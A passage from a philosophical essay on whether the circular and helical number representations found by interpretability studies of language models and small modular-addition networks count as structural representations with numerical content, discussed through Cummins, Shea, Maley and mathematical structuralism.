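They showed this by copying states between questions at layer 18. When they pasted the relevant part of the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to answer 14. These transfers produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a question about months, made the model answer February. The circle for the answer month appeared at the last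 token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama that do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Deleting them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100. This would explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums. In 17 of the 28, on questions about months, weekdays or hours, one factor responds to the starting point and the other to the amount to add. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind, so the finding partly fills the gap in the earlier account of addition.

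The circle of months matches arithmetic modulo 12, and Llama answers 82% of questions about months correctly when the step is at most a year. From those two facts alone, one would probably conclude that Llama adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle may have some other use.

### The same relations in different directions

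A single number doesn't have one fixed state inside a language model. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and other topics. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen trained further on mathematics. In the version trained on mathematics, the states for different tasks mostly varied along different directions, and the overlap between tasks was typically below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a linear transformation could usually bring the states for two tasks into close agreement, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the tasks share an arrangement of the numbers. The tasks about odd, even and prime numbers matched the others less well. Hu and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results don't show that the models use the shared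 arrangement.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested a similar idea by intervention. Their main model, Gemma4-12B-it, accepts sums as text or images. For each format, they found 22 directions in which swapping the model's state usually swaps its answer. Using the directions from one format in the other recovered only 53% of the effect. Rotating and rescaling them first raised this to 91%, but a random rotation failed.

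This is encouraging for a structural account, because the relations among the states carry over even though the directions differ. But the researchers fitted the rotation themselves, and the experiments don't show that Gemma ever applies it.

A state can also correspond to more than the digit that the model is about to write. Gemma writes 52 as a 5 and then a 2. Juan and colleagues isolated 13 directions that have little effect on the first digit. When they replaced the values along these directions with those for 57, the model still began with 5 but then favoured 7 over every other digit in 78% of cases. The model had apparently computed the whole answer before writing any of it.

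At a model's last layer, number states can be grouped mainly by the next digit the model will write. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum one digit at a time. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, the states formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit. Each cluster split further by the carry from the column to the right (0, 1 or 2). The states for wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between clusters, where the carry was ambiguous.

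### Whose shape is it?

Sometimes a probe succeeds even though the activations have no orderly shape. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, labelled numbers in web text by their order of magnitude. Probes partly predicted these labels in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but the average activations did not form a coherent curve. This doesn't contradict the helix, because 10 and 99 get the same label, which would hide any pattern within that range. Bassi and Tomar also replaced the most informative directions, but they measured the effect on the probe rather than on the model's answers.

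A clear shape may belong to a different quantity from the one researchers are looking for. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. If researchers sort activations by the last digit of the answer and find a circle, the circle may belong to the product of the two last digits, here 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. For each quantity, they checked whether a probe could decode it, whether its values formed a specific shape, whether the shape stood out more after they removed related quantities, and whether deleting the shape's directions changed the model's scores.

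Wherever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number. But only 19% of 1,330 cases passed the test for belonging to the quantity in question, and only 46 cases passed all four tests. Each case is one combination of model, operation, layer, quantity and data preparation method, so many cases overlap. The third test is also so strict that a quantity that depends entirely on another, such as the last digit of a product, will almost certainly fail it. Kumar and colleagues looked only at the equals sign, so they did not retest the helices at the tokens for a and b.

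Shapes that failed the third test affected the model's scores about as often as shapes that passed (42% and 41% of cases, respectively). An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a shape without showing which quantity the shape tracks. This is a serious gap for a theory of content, because representing the last digit of 391 is different from representing the product 21.

The language models whose internals these teams studied have at most about 14 billion parameters. The newest are Gemma4-12B-it and Ministral-3-14B, in which Juan and colleagues repeated their main results. There seems to be no comparable published study of a 2026 frontier model. Zhou and colleagues tested the commercial models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, but could see only their answers. Nearly all the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, which fits both waves of period 10 and mistakes in individual digits.

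Larger or newer models may not add with the same circles. Juan and colleagues selected the 11 directions that best matched the Fourier waves and swapped only those. The swap recovered 84% of the full effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, but 23% in Gemma4-12B-it, whose activations also form a visible circle for the last digit of the answer.

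## Why might a shared structure be enough to give a state its content?

Circles, helices and clusters are arrangements of vehicles, meaning the states themselves rather than what they represent. The philosopher Robert Cummins offered perhaps the most direct argument that a match with arithmetic could also make such states about numbers. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins (1989) concluded that an ordinary adding machine represents numbers simply because its workings match addition.

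### The adding machine

A person presses some buttons on the machine (clear, a number, plus, another number, equals) and reads the display. The way the machine is built determines which display follows which presses, and this defines a function g from presses to displays. In Cummins's terms, the machine *satisfies* g, because g relates things that the machine literally does. It can't satisfy addition, which relates numbers, because a number isn't a state of any machine. But it can *instantiate* addition by satisfying a function that we can interpret as addition.

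Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge, with one span at road level, another high above it, and a tower at each end. The lower span is the machine's process, which leads from button presses to a display. The upper span is addition, which leads from two numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation, I, which pairs the presses with two numbers and the display with one. There are two ways to get from the presses to a number at the far end. We can let the machine run and then interpret its display, or we can interpret the presses and then add. The machine instantiates addition if both ways always give the same result. In symbols, for any presses x and display y:

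g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

Cummins writes that, in the more important sense, the machine "represents numbers because it adds". Its states don't first have to represent 3 and 5 for some other reason before its behaviour counts as adding. On this view, if some interpretation meets the condition, no further fact makes the states represent numbers.

Suppose someone has mislabelled the buttons of an adding machine and crossed the wires of its display. A "5" on the display still means five to us, but to find out what it means in the machine, we would have to look for a mapping that turns the machine's behaviour back into addition. We would also say that the display was scrambled, which makes sense only if displays mean something in the machine apart from our conventions. Cummins holds that the mapping that restores the sums determines that meaning.

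This condition already excludes the coffee mugs. No process leads from two mugs to a third, so the mugs don't satisfy any function that we could interpret as addition. Cummins also wants the interpretation to be direct, so that the machine does the arithmetic rather than the interpreter, but admits having no definition of directness. Even then, rival interpretations remain, and Cummins accepts them.

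### Applying the argument to the clock circuit

The network that adds modulo 7 meets the condition if we look only at its inputs and outputs, since its answers match the sums for all 49 pairs. But a stored table of answers would meet it too. At this level, the argument supports assigning contents to the tokens but not to the activations between them.

Cummins allows us to interpret the internal states that the buttons cause, so we can also apply the condition inside the network:

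1. The embeddings place the hand for the first number at 154.3° and the hand for the second at 257.1°.
2. Later layers turn these two positions into a third, at 51.4°.
3. The interpretation pairs each position with the residue that has that turn, which gives 3, 5 and 1.
4. The result matches the sum, as it does for every other pair of residues.

By Cummins's argument, the state at 154.3° needs nothing more in order to represent three.

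The argument supports contents for the states at the start and end of the rotation, but not for every activation in between. To reach 51.4°, the circuit multiplies −0.901 by −0.223 and gets about 0.2, which doesn't correspond to any residue. The pizza circuit has a similar gap. Its midpoint for 3 and 5 lies in the direction of the mark for 4, but its midpoint for 1 and 5 lies between the marks for 6 and 0.

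We can also mislabel a network's tokens, as with the buttons, by swapping 3 and 6 throughout the training examples. The network then learns to treat the token "3" as it would otherwise have treated "6". Given "3 + 5", it answers 4, because 6 + 5 is 11, which is 4 modulo 7. On Cummins's view, the token "3" means six in that network, whatever it means to us.

The account also allows for error. If noise puts the original network into its state for 4 when the input is "3", that state keeps its usual place on the circle, so it represents four when three was correct. The toy causal theory couldn't allow this. Cummins thinks that failures in a program often have no single source, but this one clearly does. When a system gets only some sums right, as GPT-J does, Cummins would say that it simulates addition imperfectly, and that the difference between misrepresenting and not representing at all is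 a matter of degree.

### Simulations, stand-ins and maps

The psychologist Randy Gallistel applied the structural idea to animal brains in 1990. His *functioning isomorphism* is a match between a brain process and some aspect of the environment, which the animal uses to adapt its behaviour. Artiga explains in *Understanding Structural Representations* that, for Gallistel, such matches range from poor to rich, depending on how many operations the system performs on its vehicles. Numbers on football shirts are at the poor end, since we can only use them to check whether two players are the same person. An animal that combines several sources of information to keep track of its position is at the rich end. By this standard, GPT-J, which uses its number states for several kinds of arithmetic, would have a richer match than a network that only adds, whose match would be fairly poor.

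Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that a shared structure is useful because it lets us reason about a stand-in and transfer the conclusion to the thing itself. In an example that Cummins discusses, Galileo did this when he used the area of a triangle to work out how far an accelerating body travels. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed in 2004 that structural resemblance fixes the content of mental representations.

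These proposals don't all answer the same question. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, distinguishes what makes a state a representation at all from why it represents one thing and not another. William Ramsey's 2007 book used simulations like Cummins's to answer the first question. Paweł Gładziejewski later answered it by comparing representations to maps. A map is similar in structure to the terrain, and the similarity helps people find their way. People can use the map when they are nowhere near the terrain, and they can discover that it is wrong. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that such a similarity can itself cause success.

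The clock circuit is only partly like a map. Its similarity to arithmetic helps it get sums right. It has no causal contact with numbers, but neither does anything else. However, it can't discover its own mistakes. The checker, which is outside the circuit, finds them during training, but nothing finds them once training ends.

In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) defend a recent version of the view on which computation is not enough for representation. A system must also evaluate its information, for example by checking whether several sources are consistent. A typewriter responds to each keystroke but does not respond to what the text means, and they would presumably say the same of Cummins's adding machine. A circuit with five frequencies comes a little closer to meeting the requirement, because the circle for each frequency provides separate evidence about the answer.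 But all five circles depend on the same two tokens, and the circuit adds up their scores without reacting to disagreement between them.

### Why most theorists want more than a match

The main worry is that one structure can correspond to another without representing it. Nicholas Shea illustrates this with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Under some mapping, they already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. The Survey of India added a set of marks on paper whose distances people could readily use. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Shea concluded that an isomorphism can help to fix content only if the system uses it, and therefore only if it is usable.

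A system can also use its states without using the relations between them. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound arrives. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off. We can match this ratio to the ratio between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary noise. If a drug raised the cell's ratio to 100 but the cell still switched on at the right moments, the cricket would escape from bats just as well. So the cricket was using the two states and not the ratio between them.

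In the account that Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends, a correspondence between a relation among vehicles and a relation among other things helps to determine content when it meets these conditions:

- Later processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. The relation must have the same kind of effect whichever vehicles stand in it, and it can't consist merely in how later processing happens to react to them.
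- The relation among the other things matters to the system's tasks.
- The correspondence directly helps to explain how the system succeeds at those tasks.

For Shea, a task is roughly an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or a similar process has reinforced.

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains *place cells* that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat is resting or about to move, these cells also fire in sequences that correspond to routes, and cells for nearby places tend to set each other off. If the rat compares several sequences that end at food and follows the shortest, it is relying on a correspondence between which cells set each other off and which places are close together. On Shea's account, one cell setting off another represents that the two cells' places are near each other.

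If place cells differed in hue, and cells for nearby places had similar hues, the hues would also correspond to the distances between places, possibly more exactly. But nothing in the rat's brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the hues would represent nothing.

It can be hard to tell whether an animal uses the relation between its cells. Elisabeth Camp objected that the rat might just keep a list of which places lead to which. Much of the evidence about the firing sequences would be the same, but the rat wouldn't be using the relation between the cells. Shea agrees that such a list wouldn't be a structural representation, and concedes that the evidence that rats use these sequences to plan routes is not yet conclusive.

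### Do the circuits use the relation?

The small networks have a task in Shea's sense, because training reinforces correct sums and the networks then correctly answer sums that were not in the training data. It is harder to establish whether they are sensitive to relations among their number states. Later layers might respond to each state separately, as if looking it up in a list with one entry per number. The order of the states around the circle would then make no difference to how the network adds.

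Artiga notes that several philosophers have described neural networks as matching the structure of their domain. According to Artiga, they would still have to show that weakening the match between relations makes the network perform worse, even if every vehicle still corresponds to the right object.

Published work on circuits partly supports this. In the network that adds modulo 113, most neurons follow a simple wave formula, so their response to a state depends on its position on the circle. GPT-J also responds to artificial states generated from the helix formula much as it does to its own. We would have no reason to expect either result if each network simply had a separate reaction to each state.

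In what may be the most informative experiment, Zhong and colleagues cut a network's embeddings down to a single circle. Because the modulus was prime, an ideal single circle is still isomorphic to the residues, yet the network got most sums wrong. Evidently, embeddings with the right structure don't ensure correct sums if later neurons can't use that structure well. The errors also depended on the distance between the two numbers' points, regardless of which numbers they were. This is good evidence that the later neurons are sensitive to a relation between the two states.

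But none of these experiments is quite the one Artiga asks for, because deleting a frequency removes information about individual numbers and about their relations at the same time. A cleaner test would scramble the order of the numbers around the circles, then hold the embeddings fixed and retrain the later layers. If the retrained network did equally well on unseen sums, the original network's performance would not have depended on the original order.

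Llama's circle of months is a real counterpart to the neurons' hues, at least for addition. Llama does the addition before the circle for the answer appears, so the circle's match with arithmetic modulo 12 doesn't explain how the model gets the sum.

However, Shea wrote the conditions for things like maps, in which a relation between vehicles itself represents something. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, argues that theorists have often confused this with the Tower Bridge kind of match, in which the steps of a process mirror the steps of a calculation. The interventions show fairly clearly that the clock circuit's steps mirror addition and that its answers depend on them, but not that any relation between number states itself represents something.

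### The return of success

Shea brings success into the theory because we attribute contents largely to explain behaviour. In these explanations, correct representation accounts for success and misrepresentation accounts for failure. A correspondence that made no difference to success would not help explain either.

The pizza circuit shows why this requirement matters. Its neurons are sensitive to the sum of the two numbers. They are also sensitive to the difference, because of the factor that weakens the score for nearly opposite points. Sums and differences are both relations in arithmetic modulo 59, so if sensitivity were all that mattered, we would have as much reason to say that the circuit exploits a correspondence with differences as with sums. Shea's account can exclude differences because sensitivity to them only causes errors, but these count as errors because the checker rewards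 sums.

Cummins would resist this move because he thinks a requirement about function adds no constraint that the match didn't already impose. Most later theorists disagree. They think structure supplies the candidate contents and the system's task helps determine which of them count, so structure is no longer a wholly separate alternative to success. If a checker had rewarded differences instead, the same sensitivity could have helped give the states their content.

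## Is a circle of number states a structural representation at all?

On a map, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns, so a relation between vehicles (the dots) itself represents something. Researchers get a circle of number states by collecting states from many separate runs and plotting them together. The plot looks like a map of the residues, with 3 between 2 and 4, but Shea argues that a family of states can be orderly in this way without being a structural representation. One of Shea's examples is a circuit that adds.

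### Maps, dances and lanterns

A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance, and more waggles mean a greater distance. The bees that watch follow one rule for all dances, so a four-waggle dance would send them to the right place even if no bee had ever danced about nectar 400 metres away. Each watcher responds to the number of waggles in a single dance and doesn't compare it with another, so the relation between a three-waggle dance and a four-waggle dance affects nothing and represents nothing. Shea calls such a set of dances *merely organized* because similar vehicles have similar contents, but no relation between the vehicles has a content.

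Paul Revere's lanterns had even less structure. One lantern meant that the British army was coming by land, and two meant that it was coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, which makes the system *nominal*. If Revere had used a brighter lantern for a larger army, the code would have been organized.

| System | One rule gives similar vehicles similar contents | Relations between vehicles have content |
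|---|---|---|
| Map (structural) | Yes | Yes |
| Bee dance (merely organized) | Yes | No |
| Revere's lanterns (nominal) | No | No |

According to Shea, states in neural networks are typically organized, but some may be nominal. Qwen3-4B's last layer, for instance, has ten clusters of states, one for each possible next digit. If nothing downstream depended on where in a cluster a state fell, the clusters would be nominal, like Revere's lanterns.

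Shea's adding circuit has three neurons. Two of them fire faster the more objects there are in a group, and the third fires at the sum of their rates. Suppose the first two fire 30 and 50 times a second, so the third fires 80 times. We don't need to know that the first two rates differ by 20 to predict the third, and rates of 10 and 70 would have the same effect. Shea concludes that the relation between the two rates doesn't represent a relation between numbers, because it has no causal role in the circuit. The rat's place cells are different, because one cell setting off another is an event that can affect which route the rat takes.

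### Which relations does a clock circuit use?

The clock circuit also combines two states into a third. No experiment seems to have directly tested whether the circuit uses a relation between number states, but we can reason about this from the formulas.

Most of the relations on the circle are never available to the circuit. When the network adds 3 and 5, the state for 4 doesn't occur, so nothing can respond to its place between them. Only the two input states are present, and the obvious relation between them is the angle between their hands. Modulo 7, the sums 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 0 + 1 all equal 1, and an ideal clock gives them the same scores, though their hands are two, three and one hours apart. Moving both hands forward an hour, from 3 + 5 to 4 + 6, keeps the angle the same but changes the answer to 3. The ideal clock's scores therefore depend on where each hand points and not on the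 angle between them, much as the response of Shea's third neuron depends on two rates and not on the gap between them.

The pizza circuit does respond to that angle, because its scores shrink as the two hands approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this by comparing the variation in the right answer's score among sums with the same a − b to its overall variation. A result of 0 would mean that a − b accounts for all the variation. The result was 0.17 for their constant-attention network and 0.85 for their ordinary transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that groups of first-layer neurons in ordinary transformers, as well as constant-attention ones, respond most strongly when the two hands are close together. Only the networks that placed the embeddings side by side responded about equally to all pairs, as an ideal clock would.

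So a relation between number states does affect the processing in many trained networks. It's tempting to dismiss this as a mere source of errors, but there is a complication. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle in their pizza network had an accompanying circle on which nearly opposite pairs become close neighbours. By their formula, the accompanying circle's score is

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

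Modulo 7 with frequency 1, the factor in front is 0.90 for 1 + 5, where the main circle's factor is only 0.22. For 3 + 3, it is −1, and the main circle's is 1. The extra circle thus supports the right answer where the main circle is weak and opposes it where the main circle is strong. With a suitable weight, its sensitivity to a − b would help the network succeed. (In practice, the three extra circles get only 16.7% of sums right on their own, and Zhong and colleagues think they matter little to the finished network.)

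Even so, the angle probably doesn't represent the difference between the numbers. On Shea's account, it could do so only if that difference mattered to the task, and it doesn't matter to addition, since 1 + 5 and 3 + 3 are both 6. The extra circles compensate for a weakness in the circuit, not for anything about addition itself.

### Comparing the sum with the candidate answers

A better candidate is the last step, where the clock scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between the hand for the sum and the hand for c, so an angle between two hands determines the output.

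However, the hand for c is in the weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores, not in a state that occurs when the network runs. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition regularly find these weights on a circle like that of the embeddings, and the weights usually form their circle before the embeddings do. In the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt these weights from sines and cosines at the five main frequencies with an error of less than 0.55%.

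Shea's treatment of the rat suggests that such weights don't count as one of the related vehicles, since the structural representation there is the chain of active cells, not the lasting connections that make the chain possible. Letting weights count seems to make structural representation too easy to achieve. Networks that sort inputs into categories generally score each category by multiplying their last state by stored weights, so even a network that tells cats from dogs would have a structural representation at its last step.

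It is also unclear what the angle would represent. It might be how far c is from the true sum, but on the seven-hour clock with all three frequencies, the checker gives every wrong answer the same total score. The total therefore indicates only whether c matches the sum. Sameness and difference matter even in a nominal system, where Shea holds that they are the only relations among vehicles that do.

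The clock's number states therefore seem best described as "merely organized", though similar states need not stand for numbers that are close together. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of 3 are 11 and 108. If we add up the cosines of the angles between two numbers' hands on all five circles, with equal weights, the total is 2.6 for 3 and 19 but about −2.0 for 3 and 4, so the states for 3 and 4 are not similar overall. Each circle still follows one rule that links angles to residues, so the family is not nominal. But it lacks one of the benefits that Shea attributes to organized families, which is that small errors in the vehicle lead to small and often harmless errors in content. An error of one place on the circle with frequency 14 changes the residue by 8, and the checker rejects every wrong answer anyway.

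### Does attention compare number states?

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that transformers have structural representations, because attention computes relations between states. An attention head takes a dot product to measure how well two states match after learned adjustments, and the result sets how much information it copies from one token to another. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses everything it has read into one state and has no operation for comparing embeddings. A transformer can also contain several kinds of representation at once, since some of its token codes may be nominal while the distances between its activations are structural.

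Mallory accepts Shea's requirement that something in the system act on the relation. The disagreement is over whether transformers meet it, and the details of the clock circuit count against Mallory. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the attention that matters runs from the equals sign to the two numbers. The network has only one layer, so the state at the equals sign is the same for every sum when attention acts. Each dot product therefore compares a number's state with a constant, not with the other number's state.

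The head compares the numbers indirectly, because it divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so the share that goes to a also depends on b. But that share depends on where each hand points relative to a fixed direction, so it doesn't correspond to any simple relation between the numbers, such as their difference. The circles also don't require such comparisons, since Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network has circles and adds perfectly.

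Mallory's argument may work better for other tasks. If a language model decided which of two numbers was larger by having one number's token attend to the other's, a relation between number states could directly affect the answer. When GPT-J adds, however, the important attention heads seem mainly to carry the two numbers to the equals sign.

### Is structural representation just analog representation?

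Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, rejects Shea's distinction. In a thermometer, the liquid rises as the temperature rises, so one magnitude represents another and preserves its order. The match needn't be one to one, because a thermometer that moves in whole degrees gives many temperatures the same height. Maley argues that photographs and maps do the same thing in more dimensions. If so, the bee dance and the firing rates in Shea's adding circuit are simple structural representations too. Whether any mechanism uses the relations is a separate question about computation. A photograph, for example, preserves the layout of a scene but isn't a mechanism.

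Mallory concedes that the match can be many to one but still wants to distinguish the two kinds. Mallory points out that we can always add dimensions of variation to a medium without adding any operation that is sensitive to them.

Even if Maley is right, the circle may not qualify. Maley requires the representation to preserve a relation of greater and less, and residues have no such order that fits their addition. Modulo 7, for example, if 1 were greater than 0, then repeatedly adding 1 to both sides would make 2 greater than 1, and so on up to 0 greater than 6, so 0 would be greater than itself. An order that ignores addition, ranking the residues from 0 to 112, doesn't match the angles on any of the five circles in the network that adds modulo 113.

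Maley could appeal instead to cells in the visual system that fire fastest for lines at one angle and more slowly as the line turns away in either direction. Maley counts these cells as analog even though orientation also comes back to where it started. They resemble a neuron in a clock circuit that responds most to one residue and less to those further around its circle. The generalized helix is a more straightforward case because it has a straight-line component, though that component contributed little to GPT-J's addition.

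Calling the circle analog or structural wouldn't establish that it represents anything, as Maley readily accepts.

### What depends on the answer

If the circle worked like a map, the angle between the states for 3 and 5 could represent that 5 is two more than 3. If the states are merely an organized family, the relations between them don't represent relations between numbers. Each state can still represent a number, under one rule that assigns numbers to the whole family.

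The classification matters more for where those contents come from. Shea recognizes two main sources, correlation and structural correspondence, and holds that merely organized states typically get their contents from correlation. This works for neurons whose firing rates correlate with the number of objects in view. But in the adding network, the state for 3 most obviously correlates with the token "3", so on Shea's account the circle's structure doesn't seem to link the states to numbers as it was supposed to.

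Cummins's argument about the adding machine offers another way to keep the link between structure and content. On this view, the arithmetic structure that fixes content lies in how the network transforms its states, whether or not any angle between hands has a content. The circle still matters because it lets a single rule cover every sum. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani similarly define a representation's format by the computational transformations that its vehicles can undergo.

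Maley thinks this kind of match is too weak to count as structure, because virtually any program has it. Suppose one pattern of firing in a brain represents "apple", and a process replaces it with an unrelated pattern for "apples". That process would match the forming of plurals. Shea's work suggests a reply, which is to require that similar states have similar causes and effects throughout the family. The two apple patterns don't meet that requirement, but the states on each circle of the clock do.

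That reply leaves the harder problem of what the circuit adds. Shea notes that if the firing rates in the adding circuit also correlated with surface area, it would be equally suited to adding surface areas. Shea relies on correlations and the system's task to narrow down the options. In the adding network, the correlations are with tokens, so the task would have to do most of the narrowing. Without the task, Cummins's approach can explain why the circuit counts as adding, but not why it adds numbers rather than something else that combines in the same way.

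## If numbers are only positions in a structure, does a match settle which number is meant?

Some philosophers of mathematics hold that there is nothing more to a number than its relations to other numbers. The adding network could equally be adding other things that combine in the same way. If these philosophers are right, that may not be an objection, because those things would have all the properties that make numbers what they are.

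Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Ernie is taught that each number after the first is the set containing the previous number and all of that number's members, while Johnny is taught that it is the set containing only the previous number. Ernie's 17 therefore has 17 members, including 3, and Johnny's has one member, 16. The children agree about ordinary arithmetic but not about whether 3 belongs to 17, and nothing in arithmetic favours either answer. Both accounts are adequate, but 3 can't be two different sets, so Benacerraf rejects the view that each number is some particular set.

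The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* traces the idea from Benacerraf, who concluded that numbers are positions in a structure and not objects, to Michael Resnik and Stewart Shapiro. In the 1980s, Resnik argued that numerals name positions in patterns, but declined to say what makes two patterns the same. Shapiro went further and treated structures as real things that exist whether or not any objects have them. On his view, we can think of a position either as an office that various things can fill or as an object in its own right. In the first sense, Ernie and Johnny fill the office of 3 with different sets.

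### Filling a position and representing it

The view that numbers are only positions in a structure seems to be what a structural theory of content needs. If being three just means standing in certain relations, then a state that stands in the matching relations has everything the number has.

But Ernie's sets also stand in the matching relations, and they aren't about anything. They fill positions in the structure, as a goalkeeper fills a position in a team. Perhaps the network's states likewise *instantiate* arithmetic modulo 7 without representing it.

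One version of structuralism makes this reading especially natural. Hilary Putnam suggested in 1967 that "2 + 3 = 5" is a claim about every system that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic. In each system, whatever plays the roles of 2 and 3 combine into whatever plays the role of 5. Geoffrey Hellman later worked out this view in detail. If we treat arithmetic modulo 7 in the same way, the adding network is one of the systems the arithmetic describes, and there are no separate residues for its states to represent.

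Something can instantiate a structure and also represent it. The written numerals, in their usual order, have the structure of the natural numbers, and they also stand for those numbers. We still need to say what numerals have that Ernie's sets lack, and one candidate is the possibility of error. When noise puts the network into the wrong state, that state still fills its own position in the structure. It is a mistake only if the network should have been in the state that matches the first number.

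*Structural Semantics* (Johnson 2002) explains a distinction Cummins later drew between a representation's content and its *target*. The content depends on what the representation is isomorphic to, while the target is what it ought to represent on a given occasion. Someone who navigates Florida with a map of Michigan's Upper Peninsula makes a mistake, although the map is accurate. For Cummins, the target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces the representation. In the adding network, that function would presumably come from training on sums. If so, structure might supply a state's content, but something else makes the state a representation rather than just something that occupies a position in the structure.

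### Too many matches

Even the claim about content is in doubt, because one set of states can match many things. Johnson calls this "the uniqueness problem" and treats it as a main reason to revise Cummins's theory.

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, traces the worry to the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell. Russell held that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that, given enough things, we can always find relations among them with any structure we like. So if we learn only that the world has a certain structure, we learn little more than how many things it contains.

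Putnam's permutation argument makes a similar point about language. If we shuffle the things that words refer to and adjust every predicate to compensate, all the true sentences stay true. We can do the same to the adding network by reading its state for 3 as six and its state for 6 as three. Given "3 + 5", the network then adds six and five and gets one, which isn't their sum. But we can define "quasi-addition" as addition with the roles of 3 and 6 exchanged, and the network performs quasi-addition perfectly.

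Isaac replies that a claim of isomorphism makes sense only if we have settled in advance which relations matter. For example, there is another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3. We could reorder the fractions to match the whole numbers, but this wouldn't convince anyone that the two have the same order. Isaac also requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it, like the optics of a camera that produce a photograph. The first requirement excludes quasi-addition if we have settled on ordinary addition. The second is harder to apply because the mechanism that produces the network's number states connects them to tokens.

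Cummins meant his demand for direct interpretation to exclude some of these rivals. *Interpretational Semantics* gives the example of the function 2π(x + y), which has the same structure as addition. We could say that an adding machine computes this function if we multiply every number it displays by 2π. Cummins objects that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function", and here we would be doing part of the calculation ourselves.

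Directness is hard to define. Suppose someone claims that the adding machine multiplies. For 2 + 2, the display of 4 happens to be the right product, but for 1 + 3 the same display must mean 3. The interpreter has to ignore the display and work out the product from the buttons. Cummins considers forbidding interpretations that contain the function in question or that ignore the display, but finds that an interpreter could get around the first rule by using an enormous table instead of calculating, and around the second by taking the display into account in some trivial way. Some legitimate interpretations also take effort, such as reading a machine that works in base 3. Cummins therefore leaves directness undefined and argues only that it must exist, because the usual explanation of adding machines is correct and depends on it.

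A second example uses a function that is just like addition, except that its value is Richard Nixon whenever two numbers add up to 5. If we read the display "5" as Nixon, the machine's behaviour matches this function. Cummins answers that the display doesn't track anything that happens to Nixon and that the function is "cooked up", but again has no general account of what makes a function cooked up.

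The 2π example is close to the clock circuit. On the seven-hour clock, the hand for a residue a has turned by 2πa/7 radians. The network's states are easier to read as turns than as residues, so a demand for directness might favour the view that the network represents turns. A defender of numbers could reply that the network that adds modulo 113 uses five circles, and the hand for 3 points in a different direction on each. Those five positions have the residue in common.

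### Which state is 1?

The uniqueness problem remains even if we accept only ordinary addition as the operation and only residues as the contents. Take a 12-hour clock and multiply every hour by 5, keeping the remainder after division by 12:

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

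Every sum stays correct under this relabelling, because 5(a + b) = 5a + 5b. For example, 4 + 9 = 1 becomes 8 + 9 = 5. Such a relabelling is an *automorphism*, an isomorphism from a structure to itself. Multiplying by 7 or 11 also works, but multiplying by 2 doesn't, because it gives 1 and 7 the same label. Addition on this clock therefore identifies 0 and 6, whose labels never change, but only narrows down the other hours. A state that we call 3 could be 3 or 9, and a state that we call 1 could be 1, 5, 7 or 11.

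A prime modulus allows even more readings. An automorphism is determined by where it sends 1, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 1 + 1 + 1, and so on. If it sends 1 to m, it sends a to m × a. When the modulus p is prime, any m from 1 to p − 1 gives each residue its own label, so there are p − 1 automorphisms, including the one that changes nothing. Modulo 7, the state for 3 could stand for any residue except 0. Using a single code for both inputs rules out readings that shift every number by the same amount, but it doesn't rule out readings that multiply every number by m.

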